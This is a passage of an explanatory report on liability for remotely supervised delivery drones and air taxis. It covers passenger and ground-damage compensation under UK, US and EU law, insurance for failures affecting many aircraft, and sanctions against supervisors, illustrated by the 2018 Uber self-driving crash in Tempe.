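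In 2024, the Law Commission described the second defence as covering the claimant's own negligence, but article 21 of the Convention refers to a third party. The passenger's own negligence falls under article 20, which can reduce or remove her compensation even for damages below the threshold.

The word "accident" covers more than crashes. The Law Commission notes that courts in the United States and England have accepted that a sexual assault by a fellow passenger can be an accident, and suggests that such incidents may become more common without crew aboard. The carrier would then be strictly liable, even though a supervisor on the ground could do little to stop the assault.

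A passenger who suffers only psychiatric injury is worse off than someone on the ground, because English courts do not treat it as "bodily injury" under the Convention, although section 76 covers it. She also cannot avoid the Convention's rules by suing the carrier for ordinary negligence, because the Convention replaces other claims. If she sues the supervisor instead, the supervisor can rely on the same limits, unless they meant to cause harm or knowingly took a risk that would probably cause it.

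Some people told the Law Commission that the guaranteed amount may be too low in future. The Commission agreed that the solution was to update the Convention for all aircraft instead of writing special rules for uncrewed ones, and urged the government to raise the matter with ICAO.

### The same claims in the United States

In the United States, state law would govern the pedestrian's claim, and most states have no equivalent of section 76. She would normally have to prove that the supervisor or the company was negligent, so whether she received anything could depend on the missed alert. A few states, including Delaware and New Jersey, have statutes that make an aircraft's owner strictly liable for damage on the ground.

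States also differ on shared fault. If a jury found the pedestrian 20% to blame, she would lose 20% of her damages in Texas but normally all of them in Virginia or North Carolina.

US employers are vicariously liable for their employees' negligence, much as in England. The pedestrian could also argue that the company was negligent to have one person supervise ten drones. In some states, a company can block this second claim by accepting responsibility for its employee's negligence, which may keep evidence about its staffing out of the trial. In others, proof that managers knew the number was dangerous might lead to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the company.

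Many courts treat a breach of a safety rule as evidence, or even proof, of negligence. The proposed Part 108 would ban overloading flight coordinators. If the final rule keeps that ban, it could help victims by giving them a federal standard against which to judge the company's staffing.

Leloudas and Bulut explain that most states judge a design defect by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. That test suits a claim about a badly designed alert, because it would cost very little to make the alarm for a failing battery louder than the one for a trivial fault. But states disagree on whether software is a product.

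An air-taxi passenger on a purely domestic trip would also depend on state law. Many states require companies that carry paying passengers to take more than ordinary care, which makes negligence easier to prove. The Montreal Convention could apply if the passenger had booked the air taxi as one leg of an international journey.

### The same claims in the European Union

The EU has no single law on who pays the pedestrian, and each member state has its own rules on ground damage. Ireland's *Air Navigation and Transport Act, 1936*, as enacted, made the owner strictly liable in almost the same words as section 76. Germany also imposes strict liability but caps the amount according to the aircraft's weight, so a badly injured victim may have to prove fault to recover the rest.

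EU carriers must follow the Montreal rules on compensating passengers on domestic flights as well as international ones. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that these rules cover serious psychological injury even without physical injury, which is more generous than the English position.

The largest change concerns manufacturers. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products. A drone sold in November 2026 would stay under the old rules even if it injured someone in 2029. A victim could argue that an update released in 2027 falls under the new rules, because the update is itself software.

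The new directive fills most of the gaps the pedestrian would face under the 1987 Act. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, but excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers digital services that a product cannot work without, such as navigation data for a drone. A manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

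The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the pedestrian has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the pedestrian may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove each of these presumptions.

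Under Article 13 of the directive, the manufacturer cannot pay a victim less because someone else also contributed to the damage, so it could not reduce the pedestrian's compensation by blaming the supervisor. It could afterwards seek a share of the cost from the delivery company under national law. The delivery company cannot claim compensation under the directive, which compensates only individuals.

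Software that keeps learning after its sale remains a difficult case. Leloudas and Bulut think a manufacturer that supplied every necessary update might still argue that the defect developed later, as the software learned. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier, but formally withdrew it in October 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

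### Insuring against one error that affects many aircraft

UK law requires air carriers and aircraft operators to carry insurance for passenger injuries and damage on the ground. The minimum cover for ground damage depends on the aircraft's weight. For an aircraft under 500 kilograms, it is 750,000 SDR per accident, or about $1 million at the October 2024 rate. In the invented claim, the delivery company's insurer would pay the pedestrian and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

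The UK government has promised legislation that would let ministers set insurance requirements for new kinds of aircraft. The Law Commission welcomed this, but noted that the government's review had not specifically considered one remote pilot flying several aircraft. In Recommendation 29, the Commission asks the government to include such operations in its review, along with operational risk, access to data and war risk. Some of those it consulted wanted insurance to depend on the overall risk of an operation, not on the aircraft's weight or whether the flight is commercial. Weight, like the basic SORA scores, does not reflect the supervision ratio.

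Having one person supervise several aircraft can change an insurer's risk even if the average number of injuries stays the same. Suppose a company's drones injure three people a year on average, at a cost of £200,000 each, so the insurer expects to pay £600,000 a year. If the injuries happen independently, the total exceeds £1.2 million in only about one year in thirty. If they instead come from rare events that each injure ten people, the insurer pays nothing in about three years out of four, but at least £2 million in each of the remaining years. The insurer has to hold more money in reserve for the second pattern, so it will probably charge more.

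The amount the insurer pays then depends on how the policy defines an event. If the policy pays up to £1 million per event, it covers each separate injury in full but only half the £2 million cost of an event that injures ten people. The owner is still strictly liable for the other £1 million, and if it cannot pay, the victims will not be fully compensated. Counting the ten injuries as separate events would avoid that limit, but the owner might then have to pay the first part of each claim itself, which at £25,000 a claim would total £250,000. The policy should therefore state whether all the injuries caused by one missed alert or one faulty command count as a single event.

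Assigning fewer aircraft to each supervisor limits the damage from one supervisor's mistake, but not from a software error that affects every supervisor's aircraft. If several companies use the same software, one insurer could face claims from all of them on the same day. Insurers could reduce this risk by requiring companies to try each update on a few aircraft first. To price the remaining risk, insurers need data on how often exceptions occur and how many aircraft each one affects.

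Deliberate interference is harder to insure against. Someone who jams GPS signals could bring down many drones at once, and section 76 would still make the owner pay. Many aviation policies exclude war, hijacking and similar acts unless the customer buys extra cover, so a company without that cover could owe compensation to every victim and have no insurance to pay it.

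## Penalising individual supervisors

A company or its insurer usually pays the compensation after an accident, so a supervisor who makes a mistake rarely has to pay the victim. But an employer can retrain or dismiss the supervisor, an aviation authority can suspend their certificate or fine them, and a prosecutor can charge them with a crime.

### Sanctions in the United States

The FAA generally prefers counselling or retraining when a certified drone pilot makes a minor mistake and cooperates. In more serious cases it can suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate, and the pilot can appeal to the NTSB. Since 2024 it has also been able to impose fines of up to $75,000 per violation for unsafe or unauthorised drone flights. Part 107's ban on careless or reckless flying is broad enough to cover a supervisor who ignores an alert.

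Criminal charges require more than a slow response by the supervisor. Under federal law, a person who recklessly interferes with a crewed aircraft and puts the people aboard in imminent danger can go to prison for up to a year, or longer if someone is seriously hurt. If a drone kills someone, state prosecutors can also bring general charges such as negligent homicide.

Under the proposed Part 108, the FAA could not use its most familiar sanction, suspending a certificate, against flight coordinators because they would not hold one. It could still act against the company's permit or certificate, and could probably fine a coordinator who broke a rule that applied to them personally.

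Removing the pilot certificate requirement would not necessarily protect supervisors from blame. A pilot can contest a suspension before an independent judge, but a coordinator who is dismissed can rely only on employment law. The employer may have caused the problem by assigning too many drones, and dismissing someone is an easy way to show the FAA that it has responded. A reckless coordinator, on the other hand, could move to another company that knows nothing about the incident. A national register of disqualified coordinators, with a right of appeal, would deal with both problems without requiring anyone to qualify as a pilot.

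### Article 265 and the UK drone offences

In the UK, the possible penalties depend on the aircraft. Article 265 of *The Air Navigation Order 2016* (2016) sets out the general offences for pilots and operators, which would cover air taxis. Delivery drones in the "specific" category mostly come under separate offences in articles 265A to 265F. These are the maximum penalties in England and Wales:

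| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Delivery drone: flying without reasonably believing that the operator has the necessary authorisation | Unlimited fine |
| Delivery drone: lacking the required competency | £1,000 fine |
| Delivery drone: breaking most other pilot duties, such as safety checks and fitness to fly | £2,500 fine |
| Air taxi: less serious breaches | £1,000 or £2,500 fine |
| Air taxi: more serious breaches | Unlimited fine and two years in prison |
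| Endangering an aircraft | Unlimited fine and five years in prison |

Prosecutions are rare. The CAA can bring its own, and the Law Commission reported in 2024 that the CAA had won between 2 and 17 a year over the previous decade. Fines for flying without the right licence ranged from £250 to £3,000. In an exceptional case, a pilot who had also falsified his licence was fined £175,000, which an appeal court cut to £52,000. Most pilots would lose more money from a suspended licence than from a fine.

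Fines can deter companies even less. A delivery company that broke a condition of its authorisation, such as a limit on drones per supervisor, would apparently face a maximum fine of £2,500. A company flying 100 drones would save ten salaries per shift by giving each supervisor ten drones instead of five. The threat of losing the authorisation is a far stronger deterrent than the fine.

Article 265 is also hard to apply. If anyone breaks a rule in relation to an aircraft, article 265(1) treats the operator and the pilot-in-command as having broken it too. They can avoid liability by proving that they neither agreed to the breach nor knowingly ignored it, and that they exercised "all due diligence" to prevent it. Someone who broke the rule directly has a defence if they prove instead that reasonable care could not have avoided the cause of the breach.

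Suppose a ground crew leaves a bag loose in one of the three air taxis a supervisor is overseeing. Under the Law Commission's other recommendations, the supervisor would be the pilot-in-command and would have a personal duty to ensure that bags are secure. The supervisor could argue that the reasonable care defence applies because the duty was their own, but a prosecutor could argue that the supervisor must show all due diligence because the crew made the mistake. Either way, the supervisor has to prove the defence, which will be difficult if nobody recorded what their screen showed.

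Under the drone offences, a delivery company is liable only for its own breaches, while an air-taxi company would automatically share liability for its supervisor's breaches. The delivery company's narrower liability seems hard to justify, because people on the ground face a similar kind of risk from both aircraft.

In its 2026 report, the Law Commission calls article 265 unnecessarily complicated and unclear in key respects, especially the defences, and says it leads to outcomes that are difficult to explain or justify. In Recommendation 31, the Commission asks the government to reform the article. The wording will fit even less well as automation increases, because a company cannot agree to a breach with software or knowingly ignore its intentions.

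The Law Commission provisionally proposed in 2024 that the pilot of several aircraft should have the same criminal liability as the pilot of one. It reasoned that regulation should prevent companies from making unrealistic demands on pilots. The proposal is sensible only if that regulation works. If a regulator approves ten aircraft per supervisor but one person can safely supervise only four, the supervisor still has duties for all ten and may breach several at once. Courts should therefore judge reasonable care by what a supervisor could have done with ten aircraft rather than one.

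### Drunk, drugged or unfit supervisors

Three of the Law Commission's recommendations would create or copy offences for the remote pilots of air taxis:

- Recommendation 20 would make it an offence to work while impaired by drink or drugs.
- Recommendation 21 would make it an offence to work with more than a prescribed level of alcohol in the body, whether or not it affected performance.
- Recommendation 22 would ban working while unfit because of injury, fatigue, medication, sickness or a similar cause, with the same criminal sanctions as for pilots of crewed aircraft.

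The existing offences for delivery drones include breaching the duty to be fit to fly. The government said in 2023 that it intended to introduce the same alcohol limits for all drone operations as for crewed aircraft.

The alcohol and drug offences are the easiest to justify. Supervisors know whether they have been drinking and can stay off duty if they have, whatever their workload. Fatigue is different because the company writes the rota. A supervisor on a fifth consecutive night shift may not realise how tired they are, or may fear losing pay if they report it. The Law Commission would also require air-taxi operators to have a system to prevent fatigue, and prosecutors should examine that system before they charge a supervisor for falling asleep.

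### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor may also take the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

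Her argument starts from the fact that automation spreads control across many people and over a long time. An engineer may have chosen a quiet alert two years before the accident, and a manager may have raised the number of aircraft per supervisor a month before it, but the supervisor was at the screen when the aircraft crashed. The supervisor's mistake is therefore the easiest to see and to report in the news. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the human may bear the blame "accidentally or intentionally", so the argument applies even if the company never planned to make its staff scapegoats.

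The argument is that the person had little control and that blaming them protects the system and the people behind it. Both claims can be tested against a real case. An Observer column reproduced on Memex applied the argument to the safety driver of an Uber test car, alongside the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France jet.

### The Uber safety driver

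On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

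| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg but does not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard |
| About 1 second | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver begins to steer left |

Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she was neither tired nor impaired, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the software detected her, with nothing blocking the driver's view, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react can stop from 45 mph on a dry road in about 200 feet.

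The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation, but it also found serious failings at Uber. Uber had designed its software not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision, and relied on the driver instead. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

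Uber had also weakened its supervision of the drivers. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, the company had gone from two people per car to one, and that the test unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked such footage. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had recently received an award for her performance. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

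Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they later charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (WSIU, 2023). The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Elish's first claim, that the human has limited control, fits this case poorly because the driver had a clear view, a steering wheel, a brake and enough time, and her control was limited only because she was not looking. Elish's second claim, that the human takes blame that belongs elsewhere, fits much better. Uber had removed the second driver, disabled the emergency brake and failed to check its cameras, yet only the driver faced a criminal charge. A supervisor can therefore deserve punishment and still take blame that belongs partly to the company.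 The NTSB's detailed criticism of Uber shows that investigators can avoid blaming one person for everything, but it did not change who was prosecuted.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Uber driver had one vehicle to watch and could see the danger through the windscreen. A ground supervisor may have ten aircraft, sees only what the screen shows, and cannot grab the controls. If the display does not mark a problem, the supervisor may miss it even when watching carefully. The supervisor may also miss one aircraft's alert while properly dealing with another. The Uber driver also had to log events on a tablet, but it required no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash.

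The time available to react also differed. The car's software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, and only a driver who was already watching could have reacted sooner. Air-taxi companies plan to leave such split-second decisions to the automation.

Aviation regulators also usually have to approve an operation before one person can oversee several aircraft, whereas Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for testing automated cars. If the FAA or the CAA approved the staffing and the display, its judgement is part of the explanation for a failure.

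The case is therefore a good guide to how a court might treat a supervisor who watches television on duty, but it is of little help when a supervisor was monitoring the screen and missed something.

### The case for personal duties

Companies cannot control everything a supervisor does. Only the supervisor knows if they have stopped reading alerts or taken a sleeping pill, and a personal duty gives them a reason to stop working. The duty can also help them resist pressure from the company, because a supervisor who could lose their licence for exceeding the aircraft limit has a good reason to refuse when a manager asks them to take one more.

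Punishment also has a purpose beyond preventing the next accident. If a supervisor knowingly ignores an aircraft full of passengers to watch a film, and people die, retraining alone would be inadequate. The victims' families and the supervisors who do the job properly can reasonably expect more.

These arguments are convincing for choices, but much less so for lapses of attention. A supervisor cannot simply decide to notice a silent symbol. If attention fades after half an hour of watching, as it did in Mackworth's experiments, a longer prison sentence will not prevent this. The Uber driver was risking her job and Herzberg's life, but she still looked away from the road. More frequent checks of the camera footage would probably have done more than a harsher penalty, because she would have expected someone to notice when she looked away.

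Penalties for honest mistakes can reduce safety. A supervisor who nearly lands a drone on a road, partly because of a poor display, can report the mistake so that the company fixes the display, or stay silent and hope that nobody looks at the logs. If reporting leads to suspension, the supervisor has good reason to stay silent, and the unfixed display continues to put other people at risk.

### Just culture

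Aviation follows a policy called "just culture", under which people are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but are punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) promotes this policy in the UK. The Law Commission describes sanctions as a way to encourage safety and compliance more than to punish. In a 2019 case about the Shoreham air disaster, a High Court judge said that people must be able to help accident investigators "freely and without fear".

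The policy does not give anyone immunity. A jet crashed during an air show at Shoreham in 2015, killing eleven people, and the pilot was tried for manslaughter, though a jury acquitted him. Supervisors cannot predict whether a prosecutor will treat a bad mistake as gross negligence, so being completely open after a death is risky.

Delivery supervisors may have less protection than airline pilots when they report near misses. The UK's main regulation on reporting aviation incidents covers drones outside the certified category only if the incident kills or seriously injures someone or damages a crewed aircraft. Most near misses involving a delivery drone therefore fall outside it, although companies would learn the most from reports of these. The CAA could require each company, as a condition of its authorisation, to give equivalent protection to people who report near misses.

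In the United States, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid an FAA suspension or fine. This protection would help a Part 108 coordinator less, because they would have no certificate to lose and would worry mainly about their employer. The company would have to promise not to dismiss people for reporting honest mistakes, and the FAA could require that promise.

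### Partial immunity and duties on managers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than a just culture by limiting which offences apply. When an authorised self-driving feature is in control, the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the car drives. They still have other duties, such as insuring the car. If the car signals them to take over, they become responsible for its driving again once a set transition period ends. The company behind the driving system answers to a regulator for how the system drives. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

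The immunity would not have helped the Uber driver, because her job was to monitor a test car that was not ready to drive without her. It would not suit most ground supervisors either, since companies employ them to watch the aircraft. But the transition period is worth copying. In 2024 the Law Commission asked whether a remote pilot who takes over an autonomous flight should become criminally liable only at the end of such a period, which would give them time to understand a flight they had not been following.

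A fixed transition period would work badly for someone supervising several aircraft. If the period were 30 seconds in the earlier queueing example with ten aircraft, the supervisor would become criminally liable for about 28% of the flights needing help before they had even looked at those flights. Criminal liability, like responsibility for the flight, should begin when the supervisor accepts the aircraft, or when they could reasonably have accepted it given their other work. The immunity should not cover anything the supervisor has a clear duty to check without an alert, such as the weather.

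The threat of punishment would be most likely to change decisions if the law placed duties on managers. They choose the number of aircraft per supervisor, the length of a watch and whether to fix a bad alert, and they have days or months to think about each choice. UK workplace safety law already allows courts to convict directors and managers if a company's offence results from their consent, connivance or neglect. Aviation law could similarly make a named manager responsible for keeping workloads within tested limits.

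That manager can also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Under Part 108, the "operations supervisor" would be responsible for safety across the company, but executives might still control the staffing budget. A named manager should therefore have the power to stop flights and hire people, and responsibility should pass to the executives if they refuse to grant it. Duties on managers and a just culture deserve priority among these remedies because both can cover a supervisor who is watching several aircraft, whereas the immunity in road law was designed for a person who is allowed to stop watching.

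### A test before blaming the supervisor

Before penalising a supervisor for an accident, a manager, regulator or prosecutor should ask whether that person, with the workload they were given, could have noticed the problem, understood it and acted in time. They can find out by examining the timeline of the accident and replaying it with other supervisors. If the answer to any part is no, they should not penalise the supervisor for the outcome. If every answer is yes, they still need to know whether the failure was a lapse or a choice.

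| What happened | Could they have noticed, understood and acted in time? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a silent symbol while handling another aircraft | No | Change the alert or the number of aircraft |
| Noticed the alert, but the command link had failed | No, because they could not act | Examine the aircraft's lost-link procedure |
| Overlooked a weather report that most colleagues also miss in a replay | Possibly, but not reliably | Add an alarm and retrain the whole team |
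| Repeatedly forgot a procedure despite good training and a light workload | Yes | Retrain and retest, then suspend if it continues |
| Watched television and missed a clear alert | Yes | Suspend, and consider prosecution if someone was in danger |

A supervisor who is drunk during a crash that nobody could have prevented should face a penalty for working drunk, but not for the crash.
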